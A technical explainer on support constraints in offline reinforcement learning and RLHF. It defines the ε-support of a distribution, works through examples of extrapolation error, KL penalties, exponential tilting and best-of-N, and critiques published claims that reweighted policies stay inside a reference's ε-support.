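# Support constraints in policy learning: the ε-support of a distribution and how a steered policy can leave it

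## Why keep a learned policy close to a reference distribution?

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. A support constraint limits the trained system to actions that a reference distribution, usually the source of its training data, produces with more than negligible probability. Robotics researchers use such constraints when they train a controller from old recordings, and developers of language models use closely related ones.

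At each moment the environment is in some state s, and the learner takes an action a. A policy π(a|s) gives each action a probability in each state. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F.

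The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Computing it exactly is infeasible in all but the smallest problems, so a neural network estimates it from experience.

The learner ordinarily gathers experience by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, it cannot act during training and learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward, and the next state. This suits tasks such as driving, where recordings are plentiful and trial and error is dangerous. The behaviour policy that produced the recordings, often an unknown mixture of several policies, is the reference distribution, written μ(a|s).

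The same framework applies to a language model. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model takes the place of the value function. It is a second network, trained on people's choices between responses, that scores any response to a prompt. The reference μ is the model before RLHF, either the base model or a version already trained to follow instructions. In the standard setup, an episode is one prompt and one response, so there are no later steps.

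### Extrapolation error

A network that estimates values returns a number for any action, including actions that never occur in its training data. For example, if a state has five actions and the dataset contains only three of them, the network still assigns values to the other two. These values can be unrealistic, a problem that *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls extrapolation error.

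| Action | Share of the dataset | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 4.8 |
| C | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |
| D | 0% | 3 | 8 |
| E | 0% | 6 | 1 |

The estimates for A, B and C are nearly right because they were fitted to records of those actions. D and E have no records, and their estimates are 5 too high and 5 too low, respectively. These errors average to zero, but a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick D. That action is estimated at 8 but yields 3, whereas C would have yielded 7.

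Random errors would usually cause the same problem as the errors in the table. If the errors for D and E are independently +5 or −5 with equal probability, at least one of the two estimates is too high and beats C in three cases out of four. Averaged over all four cases, the highest estimate is 9.2, but the true value of the chosen action is 5.5. Choosing C every time would give 7. With ten absent actions of this kind, the chance that none of them beats C falls below one in a thousand, and in robotics, where an action is a list of real numbers, almost every possible action is absent. Fujimoto and colleagues make the general point that maximising over estimates with extrapolation error produces a persistent overestimate, even if the error is not biased upwards.

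Estimates can also be unreliable for actions that are rare in the dataset. If an action occurs only once and has a lucky outcome, its estimate rests on that outcome alone. Training also weights each kind of record by its frequency, so the network may fit rare ones loosely. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore count unlikely actions, as well as missing ones, as a source of the error. This is a reason to set the threshold at some small probability ε, as the ε-support does, rather than at zero.

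In tasks with many steps, the error also spreads to estimates for earlier actions. Training moves the estimate for each recorded step towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Suppose that a recorded action in some earlier state leads, with reward 0, to the state in the table, and that γ is 0.9. Its target should be 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, but D's estimate raises it to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and a policy that then picks D will collect 2.7. The earlier action's estimate is wrong even if that action appears in the dataset thousands of times.

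Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this bootstrapping error and express it as a recursion. Let eₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate and the best achievable value after k rounds of training, and dₖ(s, a) the new error that round k introduces. Then

eₖ(s, a) ≤ dₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[eₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

If every round adds an error of size d, the bound approaches d/(1 − γ), which is 100d when γ is 0.99. The new errors are likely to be largest for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces them there.

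A learner that could act would try D, receive 3, and lower its estimate. Levine and colleagues (2020) stress in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed dataset allows no such correction, so the errors accumulate from one round to the next. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, offline learners did markedly worse than the agents that had produced their data. After several generations of methods, *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overestimation outside the behaviour policy's support as the main challenge of the field.

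Single-step RLHF avoids the backward spread but not the selection effect. With enough candidate responses, the reward model will score some of them too high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives two reasons for keeping the policy near the reference model. The reward model was trained in that region, and the language there is reasonably good.

### The constrained objective

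The usual remedy is to maximise the estimated value while limiting the policy's difference from the reference. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, write the problem in a form that covers both offline learning and language models:

maximise E[R(s, a)] over policies π, subject to E[M(π(·|s), μ(·|s))] ≤ δ.

The states s come from the dataset and the actions a from π. R is the learned value function or reward model, μ is the behaviour policy or base model, M is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and δ is the largest difference allowed.

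The most common choice for M is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compute it, draw many actions from π, take for each one the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under μ, and average the results. For discrete actions, in a given state, the formula is

KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows as π shifts towards actions that are rare under μ, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that μ never produces. With the dataset shares from the table as μ, a policy that always chooses A has a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.5, and one that always chooses C has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.3. A policy that chooses D even once in a thousand times has an infinite divergence.

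Training code often replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises the value minus β times the divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this kind of KL term.

### How often, or which

A KL limit is a distribution constraint because it restricts how often π may choose each action, relative to how often μ does. A support constraint restricts only which actions π may choose. Kumar and colleagues write it as a threshold rule, π(a|s) = 0 wherever μ(a|s) < ε, which lets π choose the remaining actions at any frequency.

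A support constraint and a KL penalty can give quite different policies when the best action is rare but present in the dataset, like C in the table. A support constraint with ε at 5 per cent excludes D and E but lets the policy choose C every time, for a value of 7. Under a KL penalty with β = 2, the best policy's probabilities are each action's dataset share multiplied by exp(estimate/β), rescaled to add up to one. This gives C a probability of only 27 per cent, and the policy is worth about 5.1 on average, not much above the behaviour policy's 4.6.

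A smaller β would raise C's share and do no harm in the table, because μ(D) is exactly zero. In practice, however, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReFORM* that estimation errors can readmit out-of-distribution actions when the penalty is weak.

Levine and colleagues give a starker case. If the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, its data cover every action, so none is out of distribution and offline learning should go well. But a KL constraint would keep the learned policy highly random instead of letting it concentrate on the good actions. They also reproduce a small one-dimensional example in which the behaviour policy moves left, away from the goal, with high probability. Learning with a support constraint finds the best policy there, while learning with a distribution constraint does not.

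Using the same constraint strength in every state causes a further problem. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, the recorded moves mostly go the same way, and a wrong move hits a wall. In the rooms, the recorded moves go in all directions, often not towards the goal. Two standard methods with distribution constraints, each tuned for its best performance, got stuck in the rooms because they copied these moves too closely. Weakening the constraint made them run into the hallway walls. A method that approximates a support constraint succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

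Distribution constraints have, however, done better than support constraints on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because the variety of recorded behaviour there differs little from state to state. A support constraint also relies heavily on the estimate for C. If C's 10 per cent amounted to two records, the 6.8 could be as wrong as the 8 for D. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also acknowledges that a support constraint needs a more accurate estimate of where the support lies than other constraints do.

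### Policies without a network of their own

An implicit policy is defined by a procedure and has no neural network of its own to train. Examples include the greedy rule "take the action with the highest estimated value" and best-of-N, which draws N samples from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. Value Gradient Flow, the method of Xu and colleagues, moves samples from the reference through a small, fixed number of steps towards higher estimated value. The policy is the distribution of the resulting samples. Such a procedure can be easy to run but offer no convenient formula for π(a|s), which makes it harder to check whether the policy respects a constraint on its probabilities.

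Best-of-N reweights the reference's own outputs, changing how often each is chosen without creating new ones. In the table, the best of 20 draws is C about 88 per cent of the time and never D, because D is never drawn. Weighted cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the reference's samples and counts the high-value ones more heavily, also aims at a reweighted reference. Value Gradient Flow uses transport, which changes the outputs themselves. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare transport to reshaping a pile of sand, where the effort depends on how much sand has to move and how far. One of their examples is a robot arm whose records contain forward movements of 4 and 5 centimetres. Reweighting can change only the mix of 4s and 5s. Transport in steps of half a centimetre could turn a 4 into a 4.5, between the two recorded movements,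 or carry a 5 as far as 7, beyond both. Xu and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, since the records may not contain the best movement. But no records support the value estimate at 7 centimetres, just as none supported the estimate of 8 for action D.

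## What is the ε-support of a distribution?

Calling the 7-centimetre movement unsupported requires a definition of support. The standard mathematical definition, the exact support, excludes almost nothing for the distributions that most learned policies use.

The exact support of a discrete distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, which is A, B and C in the table of recorded actions. In a continuous distribution, every point has probability zero, so the distribution is described by a density, which is probability per unit of length. Its exact support is the smallest closed set that holds all the probability, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If a robot's movements are spread evenly between 4 and 5 centimetres, the exact support is the interval from 4 to 5, including both ends. If the set didn't have to be closed, there would be no smallest one,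 because removing another point would never lose any probability.

A Gaussian, or normal, distribution has positive density everywhere, so its exact support is the whole number line. The standard Gaussian N(0, 1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, lands more than 10 away from 0 with a probability of about 10⁻²³, yet 10 belongs to its exact support, and so does 10,000. Language models have the same property. At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

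p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string of tokens, including gibberish.

A constraint on exact support therefore barely restricts the policy for such distributions. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), which trains robot policies in simulation, writes its constraint as π ≪ μ, meaning that π must give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under μ. If μ is N(0, 1), the policy N(100, 1) satisfies this condition, although the two would practically never produce similar values. Their KL divergence is 5,000, which is above any reasonable KL limit.

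### A threshold above zero

The ε-support replaces "above zero" with "at least ε". Xu and colleagues define it as

supp_ε(P) = {x : p(x) ≥ ε},

where p(x) is the probability of x if P is discrete and the density at x if P is continuous. In the table, raising ε from 5 to 20 per cent removes C from the set. Raising ε can never add members.

For N(0, 1) and ε = 0.05, the set consists of the points where

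exp(−x²/2) / √(2π) ≥ 0.05.

The standard normal density peaks at 1/√(2π), about 0.399. It is at least 0.05 when x² ≤ 2 log(0.399/0.05), which is about 4.15, so the 0.05-support is the interval [−2.04, 2.04]. This interval holds about 96 per cent of the probability. The value 10, whose density is about 10⁻²², is outside it. For any ε above 0.399, the ε-support is empty.

Some papers use a strict inequality. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) and *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* both require μ(a|s) > ε, and the second also uses the equivalent cutoff log μ(a|s) > log ε. The choice affects only outcomes exactly at the threshold, such as C when ε is 10 per cent. When ε = 0, "at least" includes every outcome, while "above" includes only those with positive probability or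 density.

The word "support" can also have more than one meaning within a paper. Mao and colleagues define their support constraint with a threshold, but their theorem on approximating the support from recorded actions concerns the exact support and assumes that it is bounded. A Gaussian behaviour policy does not meet that assumption, although its ε-support is bounded for every positive ε. Mao and colleagues also use the symbol ε for a limit on divergence and for a distance between actions, and Xu and colleagues use it for a step size.

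If the behaviour policy is unknown, its ε-support must be estimated, and errors matter most near the threshold. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint* applies a fixed penalty outside the set and none inside, so a small error near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off.

When data are scarce, one can define support by the number of records instead of by probability. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which concerns a machine that takes over the work of a child's heart or lungs, treats an action as supported in a given state only if it has a minimum number of records there. A fixed count implies a different ε in different states, since 20 records are 10 per cent of 200 but 1 per cent of 2,000. If no action reaches the minimum, the policy follows the clinicians' usual behaviour. An ε-support needs a similar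 fallback because it can also be empty. For example, if 30 actions are equally common, each has a probability of 3.3 per cent, and none reaches a threshold of 5 per cent.

### Long responses

The ε-support of a discrete distribution has at most 1/ε members. If it had more, their probabilities, each at least ε, would add up to more than 1. It has at most 20 members when ε is 0.05 and at most a million when ε is one in a million.

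This limit is a serious problem when the outcomes are whole responses from a language model. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If a response has 200 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.5, its probability is 0.5²⁰⁰, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Such a response can be ordinary and still be this improbable, because there are so many ways to write 200 tokens. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a response with this average is in the ε-support only if it has 19 tokens or fewer, so any practical fixed threshold excludes long responses.

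Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because it also admits short strings that could be close to nonsense. With ε at 10⁻⁶¹, the 200-token response is in the ε-support, but so is any 20-token string whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand, since the string's probability is 10⁻⁶⁰.

One alternative is to apply the threshold to each token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) proposes a rule of this kind for generating text. At each step it discards tokens whose probability is below

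min(ε, α exp(−h)),

where ε is about 0.0009, α is a constant, and h is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and exp(−h) is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. This second term protects tokens at steps where many continuations are possible. If 10,000 tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and a fixed threshold of 0.0009 would discard them all. The term exp(−h) is also 0.0001 in this case, so with α below 1 the rule keeps every one.

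A probability threshold on each token selects different responses from a threshold on the whole response. With a token threshold of 0.0009, a 200-token response with a probability of 0.001 at every step passes, although its total probability is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. A response with 199 tokens at 0.5 and one at 0.0005 fails because of that one token, although its total probability is far higher, at about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴.

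### From completions to questions

Grouping responses also gives larger probabilities. "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" are different strings, but for many purposes they are the same outcome, and the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities. The ε-support therefore depends on what counts as a single outcome.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Invisible Leash* whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a language model solve problems that its base model could not, or mainly makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. In RLVR, a program checks each response and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The July 2025 version of the paper answered in terms of individual correct responses. It defined the base model's ε-support for a question x as the set of correct responses y to which the base model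 gives a probability μ(y|x) greater than ε.

A base model might solve a certain question 30 per cent of the time, each time with a different 200-token derivation. Each derivation has a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰, so the ε-support contains no correct solutions at a threshold of one in a thousand, or even one in a trillion. The ε-support therefore doesn't distinguish this question from one that the model never solves.

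The October 2026 revision applies the threshold to each question. Let C(x) be the set of all correct responses to x, and let p(C(x)|x) be their total probability under a model p. A question is accessible to the model if this total is at least ε. The accessible set A_ε(p) is the set of all such questions, so two models can be compared by which questions enter or leave the set from one model to the other. In the example, p(C(x)|x) is 0.3, so the question is accessible at any ε up to 0.3.

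The new definition misses some changes. Suppose the base model solves a question by algebra 10 per cent of the time and by geometry 10 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves it by algebra 80 per cent of the time and never by geometry. With ε at 5 per cent, the question is accessible to both models, even though the trained model has lost one method. Grouping the correct responses by method would reveal the loss, but this requires deciding which derivations share a method.

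A practical advantage of the question-level definition is that sampling can test it. Let s be the probability that a single response to the question is correct. In n independent attempts, the chance of no success at all is (1 − s)ⁿ. To find the values of s that remain plausible after n failures, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is slightly below 3/n.

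For n = 8,192 attempts that all fail, Wu and colleagues obtain a 95 per cent upper bound of u ≈ 3.656 × 10⁻⁴ on the model's success rate, or about one in 2,700. A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would fail 8,192 times in a row about 44 per cent of the time, so that many failures are not enough to tell such a model from one that never succeeds. Doubling the number of failed attempts roughly halves the bound, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million attempts.

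The bound also applies to only one question at a time. If a model's true success rate were exactly at the bound on each of 100 questions, it would still fail every attempt on about five of them. A list of questions that a model appears unable to solve is therefore likely to include some it can solve.

The earlier version applied the same argument to a single correct completion and concluded that a completion unseen in 8,096 draws has a probability of at most about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. This is true, but the bound is too loose to be informative about long responses. The 200-token response with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ would not appear in any feasible sample, even if training made it a billion times more probable.

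Decoding settings affect what such tests measure. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and with top-p at 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and gives all the others a probability of zero. Some responses to which the model gives a nonzero probability are therefore impossible under these settings. The bound of one in 2,700 applies to the model together with its decoding settings.

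### Units and dimensions

A density is probability per unit of length, and its value changes with the unit. Take a quantity that follows N(0, 1) in centimetres. In millimetres the same quantity has a standard deviation of 10, and since its probability extends over ten times as many units, the density is a tenth of what it was. It peaks at 0.0399, below 0.05. The 0.05-support, which was [−2.04, 2.04] in centimetres, is now empty, although the movements are the same. In decimetres the density is ten times higher, and the set grows to the equivalent of [−2.96, 2.96] centimetres, which holds 99.7 per cent of the probability. A threshold on a density therefore means nothing until one states the units. (The counterpart of the limit of 1/ε members is that the set's total length is at most 1/ε, in whatever unit applies.)

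A nonlinear change of scale can even reverse which of two points has the higher density. Some control policies draw a number x from a Gaussian and apply the function tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so that a motor never receives a command beyond its limits. Under N(0, 1), the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.13 at x = 1.5. After tanh, these points become 0 and 0.905, with densities of 0.40 and 0.72. A threshold of 0.3 before tanh keeps x = 0 and excludes x = 1.5, but a threshold of 0.5 after tanh excludes the first point and keeps the second. The ratio π(x)/μ(x) stays the same because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. The KL divergence depends only on such ratios, so it does not change either.

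High dimensions add another problem. A robot hand may need a few dozen numbers for one action, and a plan for several steps may need hundreds. Suppose that an action has 100 coordinates, each an independent draw from N(0, 1). The logarithm of the density at a point x is

log p(x) = log p(0) − |x|²/2,

where |x|² is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so |x|² averages 100, and typical samples lie about 50 nats below the peak. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.7, and 50 nats are a factor of 5 × 10²¹. The spread around this average is only about 7 nats.

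The peak density is about 10⁻⁴⁰, so any threshold of ordinary size gives an empty set. A suitable threshold exists, but only within a narrow range on the logarithmic scale. A threshold 30 nats below the peak gives a set containing about 0.05 per cent of the probability, while one 70 nats below gives a set containing more than 99 per cent.

A point can have high density even when the data contain nothing similar to it. In this example, the ε-support is a ball around the origin, where the density is highest, but almost all the samples lie at a distance of about 10 and practically none are near the centre. The action with all 100 coordinates at zero is therefore inside the ε-support, although a value function trained on these data has had no similar actions to learn from.

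### Thresholds that adapt to the distribution

Two common alternatives derive the cutoff from the distribution instead of fixing it in advance. Statisticians often use the highest-density region, which is the smallest set that holds a share 1 − α of the probability. To build it, one adds points in order of decreasing density until the set holds that share. For N(0, 1) and α = 0.05, the region is [−1.96, 1.96], which is also the ε-support for ε ≈ 0.058. Top-p sampling applies the same rule to the distribution over the next token.

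The other alternative is a threshold relative to the peak, which keeps the points whose density is at least 1/c of the maximum. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) applies this rule to likelihoods instead of densities to restrict a calculation to plausible values. Its c is large enough that the resulting region corresponds to a 99.99 per cent confidence region.

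| Rule | N(0, 1) | The same quantity in units ten times smaller | 100 independent N(0, 1) coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at least 0.05 | [−2.04, 2.04], holding 96% | Empty | Empty |
| Smallest set holding 95% | [−1.96, 1.96] | The same movements | Ball of radius 11.2, holding 95% |
| At least 1/1,000 of the peak | [−3.72, 3.72], holding 99.98% | The same movements | Ball of radius 3.72, holding about 10⁻²⁵ |

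Both alternatives give the same region after a change from centimetres to millimetres, but not after a nonlinear change of scale such as tanh. The relative threshold also needs a different constant c for each number of dimensions. For the region to contain 99.99 per cent of a Gaussian's probability, c must be about 1,900 in one dimension and about 10³⁵ in a hundred.

A relative threshold is also sensitive to narrow spikes. Suppose a robot arm's position follows N(0, 1) 99 per cent of the time and otherwise rests against a mechanical stop at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The density at the stop is about 399, more than 1,000 times the density anywhere in the main range, so with c = 1,000 the set contains only the stop and excludes 99 per cent of the movements. The smallest set holding 95 per cent of the probability would include the stop and nearly all of the main range.

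That set has its own weakness in policy learning, because it shows where most of the data are but not whether there are enough data to trust an estimate. With α at 10 per cent, the smallest set for the table of actions is A and B, which together hold exactly 90 per cent of the probability. This set excludes C, the best recorded action, even if the dataset contains 10,000 examples of it. A count threshold would keep C.

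### Comparing two ε-supports

Papers on steered and retrained policies often compare the ε-support of the new policy π with that of the reference μ. They describe the policy as staying within the reference's support if supp_ε(π) ⊆ supp_ε(μ), and as leaving it otherwise. A short lemma limits what either claim can mean.

If π and μ are different discrete distributions, then π(x) > μ(x) for some outcome x. Otherwise, every difference μ(x) − π(x) would be nonnegative. The differences sum to zero because both distributions sum to 1, so each difference would have to be zero, making π and μ identical.

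For this outcome, containment fails at every threshold ε above μ(x), up to and including π(x). At any such threshold, x is in supp_ε(π) because π(x) is at least ε, but it is not in supp_ε(μ) because μ(x) is less than ε.

The argument also works for densities that differ over a region of positive volume. Both integrate to 1, so π exceeds μ over some region of positive volume. At each point x in that region, some positive rational number r satisfies μ(x) < r ≤ π(x). Because there are only countably many rational numbers, at least one satisfies this inequality throughout a set of positive volume. If ε equals that number, π has a positive probability of producing outputs in its own ε-support but outside the reference's.

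Containment at every positive threshold therefore holds only if π and μ are the same distribution, so any policy that differs from its reference leaves the ε-support at some threshold, even if it has become more cautious. Suppose a policy drops action C from the table and divides its probability between A and B in proportion to their existing probabilities. A rises from 60 to 66.7 per cent. At ε = 65 per cent, A is in the new policy's ε-support but not in the reference's, so the new policy has formally left the reference's ε-support. But A is the most common action in the data, and the new policy takes only actions that the reference took often.

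The claim that a policy leaves a reference's ε-support is meaningful only if ε is fixed beforehand. Xu and colleagues state a theorem that Value Gradient Flow leaves the reference's ε-support, but they do not specify ε. If the theorem means some ε, it is true of any policy that differs from the reference, including best-of-N, so no such policy can stay inside the reference's ε-support at every threshold. If it means every ε, it is false, because the steered policy's ε-support is empty at a high enough threshold, and the empty set is contained in every set.

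For discrete actions, a natural way to choose ε is by the size of the dataset. An action with a probability of 3/n is missing from n independent records about 5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 records of a state, actions much rarer than 0.3 per cent may not appear, so 0.003 would be a reasonable minimum for ε. A higher value would make it likely that each action in the support has several records.

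Even at a fixed threshold, containment does not ensure that a policy's outputs stay within the reference's ε-support. Let ε = 0.05, let the reference be N(0, 1), and let the policy be N(0, 10²). The policy's density never reaches 0.05, so its ε-support is empty and containment holds. But 84 per cent of its samples fall outside [−2.04, 2.04], the reference's ε-support. The same happens when a language model's responses are so long that each has a probability below ε. The policy's ε-support is then empty, so containment holds whatever the policy writes.

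It is more informative to apply the threshold only to the reference and measure the share of the policy's probability that lies in supp_ε(μ). *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint* trains the policy to make this share large. The share is 16 per cent for the wide Gaussian and, with ε at 5 per cent, 100 per cent for the policy that drops C.

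## Can reweighting the reference take a policy outside its ε-support?

Reweighting the reference can take a policy outside its ε-support by raising the probability of a rare output past the threshold ε. Reweighting never creates an output that the reference cannot produce, so it preserves exact support. But it may not preserve the ε-support, although some papers treat the two as equivalent. Xu and colleagues rely on the claim that reweighting preserves the ε-support when they present Value Gradient Flow as a way past the limits of earlier methods.

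### Exponential tilting

The policy that maximises the value minus β times the KL divergence has an exact formula. For discrete actions in a given state, the objective is

Σₐ π(a) R(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / μ(a)].

Define a distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by exp(R(a)/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one:

π*(a) = μ(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₐ μ(a) exp(R(a)/β).

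Taking logarithms gives R(a) = β log [π*(a)/μ(a)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for R(a) in the objective, the terms in μ cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

An exponential of a finite number is positive, so π*(a) is zero exactly where μ(a) is zero, but tilting changes the nonzero probabilities. In the table of recorded actions from the first section, tilting with β = 2 raised the probability of action C from 10 to 27 per cent. At ε = 20 per cent, C is therefore in the tilted policy's ε-support but not in the reference's.

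The range of the values limits how far an action can rise. Z is an average of exp(R/β) under μ, so it is at least as large as the smallest exp(R/β). If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest values among the outputs that μ can produce, then

π*(a) / μ(a) ≤ exp(Δ/β),

and therefore

supp_ε(π*) ⊆ supp_ε′(μ), where ε′ = ε · exp(−Δ/β).

So the tilted policy stays inside a support of the reference with a lower threshold. The estimates for A, B and C span 2.7, so with β = 2 tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most 3.9. It multiplies C's probability by 2.7. By the same inequality, the share of the policy's outputs that falls outside any chosen set is at most exp(Δ/β) times the reference's share.

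The factor can be enormous when β is small. If the rewards for a language model's responses span a range of 5 and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A 200-token response with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ would still be far too rare to observe after such an increase, but a rare class of responses can become common. If one response in a billion is written in verse, and verse earns the top reward while everything else earns the lowest, the tilted policy will write almost nothing but verse.

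The reweighting factor can grow without limit if the values have no upper bound. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) and the value is R(x) = x. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(x/β) and completing the square gives N(1/β, 1). With β = 0.2 the policy is N(5, 1), and more than 99.8 per cent of its samples fall outside [−2.04, 2.04], the reference's 0.05-support. Transport, a different procedure, would give the same distribution by moving every reference sample 5 units to the right.

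### Best-of-N

In practice, one can reweight only the samples one has drawn. Only about one draw in 3.5 million from N(0, 1) exceeds 5, and the largest of 20 draws averages about 1.9, so a method that selects among 20 draws will not come close to N(5, 1).

Best-of-N has its own simple bound. It can return an action only if that action appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − μ(a))ᴺ. This is never more than N · μ(a), so

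π(a) ≤ N · μ(a), and supp_ε(π) ⊆ supp_ε/N(μ).

For a continuous distribution without ties, the density of the selected sample is N · μ(x) · F(x)ᴺ⁻¹, where F(x) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x. F(x) is at most 1, so the same bound, N · μ(x), holds for densities.

The probability of the highest-scoring action comes close to the limit. If its reference probability is 0.01, best-of-16 picks it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, against a limit of 16 per cent. With ε at 0.05, this moves the action from outside the ε-support to well inside it, and six draws would have been enough to bring it inside. In the Gaussian example, more than a quarter of best-of-16 samples lie above 2.04, compared with 2 per cent of ordinary draws.

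Since N is usually known, a developer can use the bound to calculate how rare the policy's common outputs could be under the reference. With N = 16, any action the policy chooses at least 5 per cent of the time has a reference probability of at least 0.3 per cent.

### The published containment claims

Xu and colleagues state that the earlier methods they review, including weighted cloning and best-of-N, satisfy supp_ε(π) ⊆ supp_ε(μ). The best-of-16 example contradicts this, and the lemma in the previous section shows that no policy that differs from its reference can satisfy it at every threshold. They cite as evidence the July 2025 version of the paper by Wu and colleagues, who wrote in the title that RLVR "may not" escape its origin and changed this to "may or may not" in later versions.

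The July 2025 version proves containment only for exact support. In its proof, training never samples a response that has probability zero, so the response contributes nothing to any update and its probability stays at zero. The result is nearly vacuous, because a softmax gives every response a positive probability.

A second theorem in that version concerns rare responses. Suppose that a response has a probability of at most τ under the reference, and that the current policy has a KL divergence of at most δ from the reference. One training step then tilts the current policy and mixes in a share γ of some arbitrary exploratory distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with β used as above, the new probability of the response is at most

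γ + (1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ)).

With γ = 0, β = 1, τ = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2.72 × (0.0001 + 0.1414), or 0.38. It guarantees only that the probability of a one-in-10,000 response will stay below 38 per cent, which is too weak to keep the response outside any useful ε-support.

The term √(2δ) causes most of the bound's looseness. It comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total difference between two distributions, and the theorem allows for all of that difference falling on one response. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. A divergence of 0.01 can raise one response's probability from 10⁻⁴ to at most about 0.004, and the tilt can then raise it to about 0.01, which is still a hundredfold increase overall.

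A later version of the paper does claim containment of ε-supports. Its proof assumes that training never samples a correct response whose probability is below ε. This assumption fails for long responses, because every correct derivation that training reinforces has a probability far below any practical ε. The proof then shows that K updates against wrong responses can multiply the probability of a correct T-token response by at most exp(2hTK), where h is the learning rate. It treats this increase as negligible because ε tends to zero. But the increase matters at a fixed ε. With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and h = 10⁻⁵, the bound allows a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

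Reweighting can enlarge the set of accessible questions, and its effect on a whole question, as opposed to a single response, is easy to calculate. Under RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, tilting multiplies the probability of each correct response by exp(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then rescales. This multiplies the odds of success, s/(1 − s), by exp(1/β), where s is the reference's success rate on the question. With β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 148, which raises a success rate of one in 10,000 to about 1.5 per cent. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the question was inaccessible under the reference and becomes accessible after tilting.

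In the limit as β approaches zero, which corresponds to training without a KL penalty, the tilted policy discards every wrong response and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Each correct response becomes 1/s times as probable as before, and the success rate is 100 per cent on every question that the reference could solve at all.

Tilting never lowers the odds of a correct response to any question. This contradicts part of the July 2025 version, which argues that a tilted policy can put less total probability on correct responses than the reference does, and so do worse when it has many attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each is correct with probability s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which rises with s for every k. A tilted policy that beats its reference on one attempt will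 therefore also beat it on 8,192.

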